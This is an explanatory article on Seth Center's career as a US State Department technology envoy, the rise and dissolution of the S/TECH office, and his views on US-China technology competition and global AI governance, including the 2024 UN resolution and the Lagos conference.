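# Seth Center as Acting US Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology: His Work and Public Views

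## Seth Center's career, his office and his departure

Seth Center is an American diplomatic historian who served as the US State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology during the Biden administration. Critical and emerging technology is the US government's label for fields such as artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computing, quantum information technology and biotechnology that it considers important to national power. In January 2023 the department opened the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH) to handle the foreign policy side of these fields. Center set up the office and later led it.

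The job was technology diplomacy, meaning negotiation and cooperation between governments over how to develop, trade and govern technologies. In May 2024 Center was one of two officials who led the American side at talks with China on AI risk in Geneva. Before taking the post, he had written for years, sometimes under his own name as a scholar and sometimes for institutions that published the work as theirs. As envoy he stated administration policy. To identify Center's own views, a reader has to know which job he held when he wrote or said something, and his published biographies are less clear about that than one would expect.

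### From historian to technology adviser

Center earned a bachelor's degree in history and government at Cornell University and a doctorate in diplomatic history at the University of Virginia. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that later hired him, he first worked as a historian at the State Department, where he wrote studies for policymakers. His subjects included the Iraq War, stabilisation operations after conflicts, public diplomacy, and how the United States organises its diplomacy.

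In the fall of 2016 he moved to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates US foreign and defence policy, to document the Obama administration's main national security initiatives. He stayed on after Donald Trump took office and was the NSC's director for National Security Strategy and History from 2017 to 2019. In that role he helped conceive and write the 2017 National Security Strategy.

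He then joined CSIS as a senior fellow and director of its Project on History and Strategy. The project focused on applied history, which uses historical comparisons and the origins of a problem to inform current policy decisions. CSIS also wanted him to connect diplomatic and military historians with policymakers.

After that the order becomes harder to fix. Constellation Research's *Seth Center*, a profile that carries the text of his official biography from his time as acting envoy, lists three more posts and dates none of them:

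- Senior adviser to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a commission set up by Congress. Center led the writing of its final report, which came out in 2021.
- Member of the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department's internal strategy unit. He helped to develop the department's strategic framework for cyberspace and emerging technology.
- Senior adviser at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation that grew out of the NSCAI.

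The official biography seems to list his government jobs from newest to oldest, starting with Policy Planning. If so, he joined the Policy Planning Staff after his work for the NSCAI, in 2021 or 2022. A later biography, in the Miller Center's *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026), puts Policy Planning before his NSC directorship. The official order seems more likely to be right, because CSIS described his government career up to 2019 in some detail when it hired him and did not mention Policy Planning.

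Center's most recent job "outside of government", according to his official biography, was at the Special Competitive Studies Project. He therefore worked there after CSIS and before January 2023. It is unclear from this whether he went there before or after Policy Planning, or whether he kept his CSIS post while he worked for the NSCAI.

### What S/TECH was for

Secretary of State Antony Blinken first proposed the office in an October 2021 speech on modernising the department, according to FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech*. In that speech he also announced a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which opened in early 2022. S/TECH opened on 3 January 2023.

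The State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) said the department was creating the office, known as S/TECH, because critical and emerging technologies had become an integral part of foreign policy and the competition to develop and deploy them was intensifying. The office was to provide expertise, develop and coordinate policy across the department, and deal with foreign partners. The announcement listed its fields as biotechnology, advanced computing, AI and quantum information technologies, and said the office would work closely with the bureaus already active in these areas.

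By March 2023, S/TECH had its own mission statement on the State Department's web page, *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology*, and rivalry now came first. The office's mission was to ensure that the United States carried out an international strategy that "furthers its competitive advantages" in these technologies. S/TECH would be the department's focal point for strategic competition, the long-term rivalry between states for military, economic and political advantage short of war, and also for cooperation with allies and partners. Center had to speak for both aims, which sometimes conflict because a government that wants to stay ahead in AI may also want its rivals to agree to rules for it.

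He reported to Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman through Nathaniel Fick, a former cybersecurity executive who was ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy. In *Statement for the Record*, Fick (2023) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2023 that he oversaw both the envoy's office and the cyberspace bureau, and that Blinken had given them a single mission, "to shape the terms of the technology future". He also said that in geopolitical competition "tech is the game".

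Responsibilities were not sharply divided between the two organisations. The cyberspace bureau had divisions for international cybersecurity, for internet governance and technical standards, and for digital freedom, while S/TECH dealt with AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. But Fick listed both organisations' subjects together, from AI and biotechnology to undersea cables and satellite communications, without saying which organisation handled which. Two other units in the department, the secretary's science and technology adviser and the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, worked on related issues.

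Neither S/TECH's founding announcement nor its mission statement gives a budget or staff count. The best indication of its size comes from July 2025, when the department dismissed the office's five civil servants, who worked alongside an unstated number of Foreign Service officers. By comparison, the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, also small, had about 20 people.

### Deputy envoy, then acting envoy

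The State Department appointed Center as deputy envoy, with instructions to "stand up and build out the office". It did not name an envoy, so he was the most senior person in the office from the first day.

The programme for the Space Policy Institute's *Science and Technology Diplomacy* (2023) shows that he was still deputy at the end of May 2023, when he gave the keynote speech at a George Washington University seminar. By 12 October the White House was calling him "Acting Special Envoy". An acting official carries out the duties of a post that has no permanent holder. Neither document explains the change.

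Journalists were slow to adopt Center's new title. *State Department Appoints Top S&T Adviser After Long Vacancy* (McKenzie, 2023) reported on 24 October that the department had yet to announce an envoy and had named only Center, as deputy. *US has shared AI security interests with 'every country around the world'* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) still called him "deputy envoy" in February 2024. Official use of the new title predates both reports, so they do not show that he became acting envoy only later that spring.

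Nobody seems to have held the post permanently. Ballotpedia's *Special envoys by administration* lists 47 envoys whom Biden appointed, including Fick, but none for critical and emerging technology. The list may have gaps, but it includes much more obscure posts. The White House was also still calling Center "acting" in May 2024, well over a year after the office opened.

Center worked with senior officials even as acting envoy. The White House's *Upgrading the U.S.-Singapore Strategic Technology Partnership* (2023), the October document that first used his acting title, describes the first session of a regular dialogue between the two governments on these technologies. Center, representing Blinken, led the American side with Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser. They met with two Singaporean ministers.

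The United States and Singapore set up a working group on AI governance. They welcomed a completed "mapping" between the American government's framework for managing AI risk and its Singaporean counterpart, AI Verify, which shows companies how the two frameworks correspond. They promised to share more information on the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They also planned joint work in biotechnology and a memorandum of understanding on defence innovation between the US Defense Department's Defense Innovation Unit and Singapore's Ministry of Defence. These were government policies negotiated by many departments, and the document does not credit any of them to Center personally.

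On 13 May 2024, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) named him as joint leader of the delegation to Geneva, with Tarun Chhabra of the NSC. On 19 June he was in New Delhi while Sullivan visited for talks on the US–India technology initiative, and he met the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business group. USISPF (2024) used the acting title in its notice and called the discussion "engaging", but gave no details of it.

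### His departure and the end of S/TECH

According to the Miller Center's biography, Center was acting special envoy "from 2023 to 2025", which would mean he left in 2025. The biography gives no month or reason for his departure. Whether he resigned, reached the end of an appointment or lost his job is undocumented.

The change of president in January 2025 does not by itself explain Center's exit, because he had worked at the NSC under both Obama and Trump. Fick, who held a political appointment, left the month Trump returned to office. Reports on the cuts that followed at the State Department do not mention Center.

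Those cuts began with a plan that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced on 22 April 2025. The plan would close 132 offices and eliminate about 15% of the department's domestic staff, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025). The cyberspace bureau would move from the deputy secretary's office to the department's economic wing, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats would cover cybersecurity and AI.

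S/TECH did not appear in the plan. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that week that Adam Segal, who directed the programme on digital and cyberspace policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, had noticed that the office appeared to be dissolved. Segal expected the wider plan to cause "fragmentation and turf battles over tech policy". However, the department had not announced a decision on S/TECH, and two weeks later *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office* (McKenzie, 2025) still listed it among the offices rumoured to face consolidation.

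In July, the department fired all five of S/TECH's civil servants, according to three people who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Some Foreign Service officers remained, with no word on what would happen to them. The cyberspace bureau lost between nine and 11 people on 11 July, and the department started to divide up the rest of the bureau.

A State Department spokesperson defended the reorganisation as a whole, saying that many of the offices due to close had outlived their purpose or were "simply duplicative", but did not mention S/TECH by name. The charge of duplication has some force for S/TECH, because its subjects overlapped considerably with those of the cyberspace bureau under the same ambassador. The department could have merged the two, but it broke up the bureau, which was the larger. Because of that, Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, predicted uncoordinated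 policy and turf wars.

No published order abolishing S/TECH has surfaced, but by early 2026 there was little sign of the office. In February, the list of special envoys from the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' professional body, included envoys for Greenland and for industrial competitiveness but none for critical and emerging technology (AFSA, 2026). In Senate testimony in March, DiNanno (2026) listed the "newly established" Bureau of Emerging Threats among the units in the department's arms control and security wing.

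That bureau is the closest thing S/TECH has to a successor. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) lists five offices within it, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Its remit includes the misuse of AI and quantum computing, which overlaps with S/TECH's former work. But its purpose is narrower, because it concentrates on threats from adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, whereas S/TECH was also meant to build technology partnerships with friendly governments. It is unknown whether any of S/TECH's remaining staff or files went to the new bureau.

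Fick's old position stayed vacant until August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady, an official at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Matishak (2026) wrote in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that it was unclear how much influence Cassady would have, because the reorganisation had split the cyberspace bureau into three and cut its staff.

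### Since leaving government

Center has returned to academic life and still works on technology policy. By March 2026 he was a senior fellow at the Johns Hopkins University School of Advanced International Studies. That month he returned to the University of Virginia for a panel on who sets the rules for AI, with the political scientist Allan Stam and Astri Van Dyke, who directs Google's global competition policy team.

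In April he and Daniel Remler, the State Department's former AI coordinator, discussed in Washington how AI diplomacy had changed between the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the later one in Delhi (Johns Hopkins SAIS, *Lessons in AI Diplomacy*, 2026). Remler had negotiated several of the main international texts on AI and had taken part in the dialogue with China.

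His experience with Chinese officials has kept him in demand. On 22 September 2026, the week of a summit between the United States and China, National Public Radio interviewed him about the earlier AI talks, and he was by then speaking for himself. *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026) introduced him as a former diplomat with doubts about the meeting.

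## His views on technology competition with China

Center set out his views most fully in *Tech-Politik*, a policy brief that he and Emma Bates, a research associate on his history project, published with CSIS in December 2019. CSIS takes no policy positions, so the opinions are Center's and Bates's, though it is harder to separate his from hers. Bates alone wrote a 2020 report on Sputnik for CSIS's *Project on History and Strategy*, so she may have contributed more than Center to the brief's pages on Sputnik.

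Center and Bates shared the common worry in Washington that the United States was losing its technological lead. China had gained ground through central planning, heavy state spending and the purchase or theft of foreign companies' intellectual property, while American federal support for research had been shrinking since before the Cold War ended. But they distrusted the history people cited to argue for a response, especially the hope for another "Sputnik moment" that would frighten the country into spending. Center's project had invited five historians to private discussions in autumn 2019, and the brief examines five historical episodes.

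### Five historical cases

One example is the early history of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds basic research. Vannevar Bush, who ran the federal research effort in the Second World War, proposed permanent support for science in 1945. Few people objected to the aim, but the NSF wasn't created until 1950 because politicians disagreed about which regions would get grants, who would own patents, whether to include social science and who would be in charge. In 1952 the NSF had $3.5 million, barely enough to staff its building, while the Defense Department was spending about $1 billion on its own research, nearly 300 times as much.

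Fear of the Soviet Union did not change this at first. Some powerful members of Congress, including the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, thought that the NSF's work on education amounted to a federal takeover of local schools. In 1955 the NSF produced a detailed study of Soviet scientific training. Congress then gave the NSF $40 million and raised its education budget eightfold. Center and Bates concluded that specific figures about a rival can persuade legislators when general alarm has failed. They inferred this from the order of events, so there may have been other causes.

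The money had started to arrive before October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Center and Bates treated the launch as a political crisis for President Dwight Eisenhower more than a technical shock. Both countries had announced plans to launch a satellite, American missiles were more advanced than anything Sputnik demonstrated, and the United States could have launched one a year earlier if Eisenhower had made it a priority. He also saw some use in a peaceful Soviet flight, because he wanted space to be neutral ground for research. But he was already under pressure over a recession and his use of force to integrate a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, and his opponents blamed his thrift for a Soviet win. Eisenhower complained that "one had only to say 'moon' or 'missile' and everyone went berserk."

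Other histories mostly agree. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, found that the launch had not surprised the government and that press stories of an intelligence failure were wrong. Center and Bates called Eisenhower slow to react, but NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* reports that four days after the launch he asked his defence secretary to have the army ready a rocket for a satellite. The order then took a month to reach the arsenal.

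Center and Bates conclude from Sputnik that a shock can get a proposal through Congress only if someone has already written it. Before the launch, plans were under way for the student loans, science grants and language training in the National Defense Education Act of 1958, and NASA existed in almost all but name.

Their argument about funding draws on the history of Silicon Valley, where they emphasise decades of defence contracts over the popular story of garages and free markets. Lockheed, an arms maker, was the valley's largest employer from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s. The moon programme needed light, powerful transistors, which local companies specialised in, and the government bought new technologies long before they had a commercial market. Much later, Larry Page and other graduate students developed the first Google search engine with a grant from the NSF and the Pentagon's research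 agency. The government paid Stanford University and local contractors and largely let them manage their own work.

Center and Bates also credited tax breaks for start-ups, a 1965 law that let in more skilled immigrants, and California's ban on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so it is hard to say how much the federal money did by itself. Washington paid for computing in other start-up towns too, but they did not follow what happened to those towns.

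The Soviet government ran its science from Moscow, but Center and his co-authors were careful not to treat its failure as inevitable. By 1991 the country had the world's largest scientific community and perhaps half of the world's engineers. Central control worked well for mathematics, geology and rockets, and it could protect an unfashionable line of research for years if the scientist had a powerful patron. But bad decisions were very hard to reverse. In 1948 the government banned genetics research, and the country lost much of the benefit of molecular biology and hybrid crops. In the early 1960s officials decided that Soviet computing was falling behind and committed the whole effort to copying IBM's 360 computer. They wrongly assumed that computers would improve at the steady pace of older technologies, and they had given up the broader research that might have let them catch up.

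Center and Bates also examined a case from before the Cold War, German-Soviet military cooperation in the 1920s. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from rebuilding its armed forces, and the Soviet Union was also an outcast. German firms and officers made and tested aircraft, artillery and chemical weapons on Soviet soil, and the Soviets got capital, parts and know-how in return. The two countries began by trading goods with both civilian and military uses, moved on to arms production and ended with joint training at shared bases. In all, 255 German firms did business the treaty prohibited. As many as 55% of Soviet tanks depended on German parts, and within 15 years the Soviet Union went from making no aircraft to having the largest air force in the world. The arrangement ended when Hitler came to power and revived briefly after the two countries' 1939 pact.

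### What the cases can support

From the American and Soviet cases, Center and Bates concluded that "throwing money at the problem" is underrated. By this they meant that the government should invest for the long term, encourage competition, buy the results and leave the research to many separate universities and firms. They wanted the spending because it strengthens the economy. They argued that the moon landing does not show that a crash programme defeats a rival, because the Soviet system would have collapsed whatever American scientists did. None of the five cases tests that counterfactual claim.

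Center and Bates concluded from the German case that working with a rising adversary "may not be an irrational decision". They saw the same logic in democracies that accepted Chinese investment despite the political influence that came with it, and they advised American planners to expect more of this. They were explaining how states behave, not recommending cooperation with China. The German case would be a poor argument for cooperation, since the Soviet Union helped to arm the country that invaded it in 1941. Center and Bates also warned that a state can empower a future enemy for a quick benefit.

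They also argued that shutting several states out of the international order can push them together, because the states gain a common enemy and outsiders are poorly placed to police trade between them. This is their most interesting conclusion and probably their weakest. Britain and France could hardly have missed the German violations, but they were reluctant to confront either side, and they controlled exports from their own territory without trying to stop trade between the two. A supporter of tough enforcement could therefore argue that isolation failed because nobody enforced it.

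Five cases are few for a general rule, and three of them, the NSF, Sputnik and Silicon Valley, are not independent, because they belong to the history of one country in the same few decades. Center and Bates picked episodes that bore on arguments then going on in Washington, which is a good way to correct a myth but doesn't show how often something happens. None of the cases involves the United States competing with a major trading partner, as it did with Japan in the 1980s. They work best as counterexamples to the idea that high-technology industry grows best without government, which a single case can refute. Showing that federal money usually pays off would take many more.

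Center and Bates acknowledged the limits of the Soviet comparison. Exchanges between American and Soviet scientists were rare, but by some measures China had been the largest scientific partner of the United States for decades. China's economy had become competitive and dynamic, even though the state manipulated it. Stalin could make consumers go without for the sake of research, and it was unclear whether Chinese nationalism would let today's leaders do the same. TNSR's *Are the United States and China in a New Cold War?* reports that US–China trade grew from $2 billion in 1979 to $636 billion in 2017. The Soviet bloc never had comparable trade ties with the West.

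The biggest difference between China and the Soviet Union is wealth, and it weakens Center and Bates's case for decentralisation. The Soviet Union made concentrated bets, such as copying IBM, partly because it could not afford to back several approaches at once, as China can. Center and Bates noticed this, and wrote that a rich centralised system could make huge mistakes and "still achieve equally huge successes". If they were right, the Soviet failure in computing is a poor guide to how China will do in AI.

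### History as a tool for policymakers

Center described the method behind these views in *We Can Always Learn More History*, a History News Network interview from his years at CSIS. He said history can help in two ways. Comparing a problem with an earlier episode helps separate what is new from what is familiar. Studying the history of the problem itself shows why earlier officials made a decision and whether their assumptions still hold. In his experience, officials change jobs so often that the reasons for a policy can seem like ancient history to them.

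Center said the main obstacle is time, because a historian has to reach busy people before they act. Officials also tend to think their problem has no precedent, especially when the obvious precedent ended in disaster. Center thought few challenges were truly novel.

Center's project used the Cold War as a test case, asking historians to assess the many ways in which people were using it to understand relations with China. He wanted to make the comparison more precise, but he also asked whether anyone should use it at all if the differences outweighed the similarities. He did not answer that question in the interview, saying only that history "does not lend itself to basic mathematical formulas".

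This work led to a public CSIS event in 2019, *China, the United States, and the Cold War*, which asked how much harm the comparison could cause. Center gave the opening remarks, and the panel included Melvyn Leffler, a Cold War historian who had supervised Center's doctorate. According to the invitation, people who feared a spiral of insecurity took the Cold War as a warning, while those more worried about Chinese power used it to rally support and as a source of lessons.

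USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today’s U.S.-China Rivalry* identifies two ways the analogy could do damage. Leaders who remember that the Cold War stayed cold may assume that this rivalry will too, and take risks as a result. They may also come to see every Chinese gain as an American loss. Both dangers fit Center's concerns, though he did not describe them this way himself.

The organisers had also asked whether there were better comparisons, and Center and Bates looked for some in *After Disruption* (2020). They asked seven historians how international order had emerged from wars, pandemics and revolutions between the Peace of Westphalia and the 1970s. The historians wrote the essays, but Center and Bates drew the lesson that the appeal of democracy and free markets would depend on whether Americans and their allies proved "worthy of emulation and capable of adaptation". If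 they did not, Center and Bates wrote, others would build their own order.

### The official texts he helped to write

Center helped draft Trump's National Security Strategy. In an essay carried by History News Network, a historian of the US–Soviet conflict linked that document to the idea of a new cold war and argued against applying the Cold War analogy to China.

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) rejected the assumption that trade and membership of international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners: "For the most part, this premise turned out to be false." It called China a revisionist power that wanted to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific, and attributed part of China's military growth to its access to American innovation, including the universities. It therefore proposed to protect the network of laboratories,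 universities and companies that turns ideas into products, with measures including stronger screening of foreign investment and possible limits on foreign science students. It remained open to cooperation with China "from a position of strength", and added that China's intentions were not necessarily fixed.

Experts immediately disagreed about how new the strategy's view of China was. In *What to Make of Trump’s National Security Strategy*, a set of responses introduced by Inboden (2017), Zach Cooper and Mira Rapp-Hooper welcomed the harder view of China but doubted that the administration was acting on it. Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson saw more continuity, noting that the Obama administration had also written of managing competition with China from a position of strength.

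Center had a large but not decisive role in writing the National Security Strategy. Inboden singled out Center and Nadia Schadlow among the national security adviser's staff for drafting the strategy and getting it through the government. Statecraft's *How the National Security Strategy Gets Made* calls Schadlow its lead architect. According to CSIS's *Giving the New National Security Strategy the Attention It Deserves*, Trump reviewed the document and altered it "in some depth".

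One passage in the strategy resembles the way Center explained the use of history in his interview. The drafters urged the country to consider "what is enduring about the problems we face, and what is new". But the strategy and *Tech-Politik* differ on public spending. The drafters supported early-stage research, but they also blamed government intrusion for slow growth and promised to restrain federal spending. Two years later, Center and Bates used Silicon Valley to argue for massive federal spending. He may have changed his mind, or he may never have held the official view. Either way, the strategy is not reliable evidence of what he believed.

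The NSCAI's 2021 report is closer to what he had published. NSCAI's *Staff List* names him as one of two senior advisers, and according to his official biography, he led the writing. But the report's positions are those of the commissioners, who voted to approve the text at a public meeting, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported. The commission had 15 members and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

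NSCAI's *Final Report* opens by stating that no comfortable historical reference captures the impact of AI on national security, and that the AI race is not like the race to the moon. This is consistent with Center's views in 2019. A few pages later, the commissioners call for a National Defense Education Act II, named after the Sputnik-era law whose origins Center and Bates had traced. They warn that China could take the lead in AI within a decade, and want the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026.

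They also wanted much more central direction than *Tech-Politik* had called for, with a White House council under the vice president and a national technology strategy. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they denied that this meant a state-directed economy. They proposed "targeted disentanglement" from China, which meant cutting ties in sectors critical to national security while keeping other trade and joint research. Like Center and Bates, they thought the two countries' links were too deep and too useful to cut completely.

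The commissioners also wanted regular talks with China. The NSCAI's 2021 action plan proposed a high-level dialogue, led by the State Department, on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Its purpose was partly to find joint projects on problems such as climate change and partly to air complaints. The plan left military AI to a separate security dialogue, so that quarrels elsewhere in the relationship would not disrupt talks about avoiding war. For nearly a decade, China had resisted American attempts to start a security dialogue of this kind. When Center helped lead talks on AI risk in Geneva three years later, he was taking up an idea he had worked on as a staff writer.

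The NSCAI report is hardest to reconcile with *Tech-Politik* on technology alliances. In *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the commissioners called for a coalition of like-minded countries that would set standards, coordinate export controls and offer alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. Their list of five parts of the authoritarian challenge does not include the danger that Center and Bates had seen in the German case, that excluded states will help one another. The proposed dialogue with China would soften the exclusion but would not address cooperation between China and Russia.

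According to the same chapter, nobody at the State Department was clearly in charge of emerging technology, and allies did not know which senior official to call about AI, quantum computing or biotechnology. Less than two years later, the department opened S/TECH to cover those subjects and put Center in charge of building it. In the founding announcement, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command also published, the department promised "a center of expertise and energy" for technology policy. The office closely resembles what the commission advised, but no published record seems to show that the advice led to its creation. S/TECH also did not fully solve the problem, because its work overlapped so much with the cyberspace bureau's.

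### Speaking as an official

As acting envoy, Center took part in a discussion at the Army-Navy Club in Washington on 10 May 2023. NESA Center's *Washington Seminar Discussion* (2023) lists among its topics rivalry with China and Russia, cooperation with allies, and partnership between government, business and universities. *Tech-Politik* had already covered China and that partnership, but it did not discuss cooperation with allies and mentioned Russia only as history.

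Three weeks later he gave the keynote at George Washington University, at an event on science diplomacy and the country's "new techno-industrial strategy". The Space Policy Institute recorded it, but there seems to be no transcript or press report of his speech, so it adds no firm evidence of his views. The programme lists a panel after his speech with a State Department colleague, the science counsellors of the European Union's delegation and the Japanese embassy, and a representative of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

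Center's job had changed more than the subjects he worked on. At CSIS he could ask whether a popular analogy was harming American policy, or suggest that Eisenhower had been right to hesitate over a crash programme. As deputy envoy he spoke for an administration that had already chosen its strategy, and for an office whose stated mission was to further American competitive advantages. But by February 2024 he was also talking publicly about security interests in AI that the United States shared with China.

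## His case for worldwide agreement on AI: the UN resolution and the Lagos conference

"AI safety and risk, this truly needs to be a global conversation," Center said at a *Foreign Policy* magazine event in February 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW. He thought the United States could have that conversation with China despite sanctions and political tension, because "Chinese-backed companies are developing powerful AI systems" and every country had an interest in a common framework for managing the risks. He was stating administration policy, but his position fits the warning in *Tech-Politik* that shutting states out of the international order can push them together.

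Center said the administration had "thought geometrically" about its diplomacy, starting with domestic policy and expanding outward. A law journal note, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), describes most of the steps. In July 2023 the heads of seven American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, and in October President Biden ordered developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. That month the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. In November, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park. The broadest forum was the United Nations, where American diplomats were already negotiating a resolution when he spoke.

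Center accepted that countries would regulate AI differently and did not expect these efforts to produce one set of laws. He saw an emerging consensus "at least at the architectural level", but also "a real diversity of views" on how to balance risk against opportunity. Accepting these differences made agreement much easier to reach, but it also meant that governments could sign up to the same principles and still ask very different things of the companies building AI.

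### The resolution of March 2024

The General Assembly adopted the American text on 21 March 2024. The resolution, the Assembly's first on AI, covers only non-military uses. Much of it concerns the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims in areas such as poverty, health and education that UN members set in 2015 and hoped to meet by 2030.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses mostly soft verbs. Member states "encourage" one another to write rules for AI, to look for risks before systems go into use, and to let users and outsiders report faults and misuse. They "call upon" one another to help developing countries with training, funding, computing resources and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse. The strongest passage asks states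 to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights, but it doesn't appoint anyone to decide which systems those are. The text also leaves room for "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches", as Center had said it would have to.

*The UN adopts a resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that American officials worked on the wording with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba. The drafters met some of developing countries' requests by adding language on the threat to jobs and the need for electricity and broadband, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). China did not sponsor the 11 March draft, but it became a sponsor before the UN adopted the resolution. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, had been seeking China's support since December.

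The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, with 123 countries as co-sponsors. Joining a consensus commits a government to less than a recorded yes vote, because it means only that the government did not object strongly enough to force a vote. Assembly resolutions of this kind have no legal force, and this one created no rules and started no process for drafting a treaty.

Center's documented part in this is small. In February he confirmed that the United States was taking part in the UN effort. Days before the adoption he spoke at a State Department briefing on AI for ambassadors and their deputies from 90 countries, according to CDT, a digital rights group whose chief executive was on another panel there. CDT does not say that the briefing helped win co-sponsors, though it may have. Published accounts of the negotiations credit Thomas-Greenfield and do not seem to mention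 Center. He ran the department's office for AI diplomacy, so he may well have done more than was reported.

### Lagos and the question of access

Six months later, on 10 and 11 September 2024, the United States and Nigeria held the Global Inclusivity and AI: Africa conference in Lagos. Center put attendance at nearly 400 leaders from 13 African countries, while the U.S. Embassy and Consulate in Nigeria's *United States and African Partners Advance Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue* (2024) puts it at more than 370. The embassy promised further work on governance, access to AI tools, business partnerships and the use of AI in farming and health, but announced no binding agreement.

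Center explained the reasoning at a press briefing on 18 September with Joy Basu, a deputy assistant secretary of state for African affairs. Many African governments were writing national AI strategies, and the African Union had one for the continent. He wanted "governance frameworks that work across boundaries" (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing*, 2024). A start-up in Lagos would presumably find it easier to sell in Nairobi if Nigeria and Kenya had compatible rules.

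A Nigerian reporter asked about a 100 million naira AI fund that the government had set up with Google. The fund was worth only about $60,000, and local developers were unimpressed. Center did not defend the amount, but said that governments should act as catalysts, that private companies would have to deliver much of the training, and that skills were "really central". The other need was compute, the hardware and processing time used to train and run AI systems.

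Bloomberg then asked how Africa could host AI with so few data centres, a question Center called "the artificial intelligence question of the year". He saw two ways around the shortage. Developers could take an open-source model, which anyone can download and modify, and adapt it to a local language or problem using a small amount of hardware. They could also use large data centres elsewhere through the cloud and avoid the cost of building their own. Neither route requires a country to train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time.

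Cloud access, however, needs a good connection. Day (2024), in *U.S. Development Agencies Should Embrace AI to Transform the U.S.-Africa Relationship*, reported that nearly 40% of Africans had broadband and that only a quarter of rural areas had 4G or better. Center had raised the problem of rural connectivity in an earlier answer about health care. Cloud users also depend on a foreign company that can raise its prices or, if its government insists, cut them off. An open model is safer in that respect, because nobody can easily take back a copy already on a local machine.

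Five days after the briefing, the State Department announced a partnership with eight American technology companies to expand access to compute, training and local data. In *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development* (2024), Blinken put the total commitment at over $100 million, including $33 million in American foreign aid. At the same event, Microsoft's president said his company alone would spend more than $12 billion over two years on AI data centres in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. Center had been right to expect private companies to provide most of the infrastructure, which also meant that Washington had limited influence over where it went.

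One questioner asked how the United States planned to compete with China over AI investment in Africa. Center called AI "a common global enterprise" and pointed to the UN resolution, which was adopted by consensus with 123 co-sponsors, but did not mention China. Day took the opposite approach the following week, arguing that American AI projects would give African countries an alternative to China's "opaque economic partnership practices" and that the opportunity would not last long.

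Center's answer is poor evidence that he had stopped thinking about competition, since his office existed partly to further American competitive advantages and he had good reason not to describe Africa as a prize to African journalists. But the resolution was an odd thing to cite, because China had co-sponsored it and was by then using the UN to court the same countries. In July 2024 the General Assembly had adopted another resolution, led by China and supported by the US, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Fortune (2024) reported that this resolution also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and that China's ambassador said American actions did not foster an inclusive one.

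### Where the 80 percent came from

At the briefing Center repeated an existing estimate that AI could speed up progress on many of the Sustainable Development Goals, "perhaps up to 80 percent". A year earlier, Blinken had said at an event in New York that "experts estimate" AI could advance nearly 80% of the goals and their targets, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *United States decries downturn in SDGs performance, advocates AI*. The UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, used almost the same number in September 2024 and credited it to "recent studies".

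None of them named a study, but the likely source is *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020). For that paper, experts went through the 169 targets under the 17 goals in a structured exercise, looking for published evidence and agreeing on whether AI could help or hinder each one. They found it could help with 134, or 79%.

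They also found that AI could hinder 59 targets, or 35%, which the officials left out. A target can appear in both groups. For example, AI can find areas of poverty in satellite images, but it can also widen inequality by raising the qualifications that jobs require. Vinuesa and colleagues warned that small farmers might be unable to afford advanced equipment, that language software absorbs prejudice against women from news articles, and that large computing centres use a great deal of energy. When they gave more weight to better evidence, the figures fell to 71% helped and 23% hindered. They suspected that the share hindered fell further partly because AI research methods favour positive results.

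The 79% is the share of targets with published evidence of a possible benefit. It does not measure how much faster the world would reach them, and many of the studies took place in laboratories or used small datasets and prototypes. Center's "up to" and "perhaps" were reasonable hedges, but his listeners could easily have mistaken the number for a forecast.

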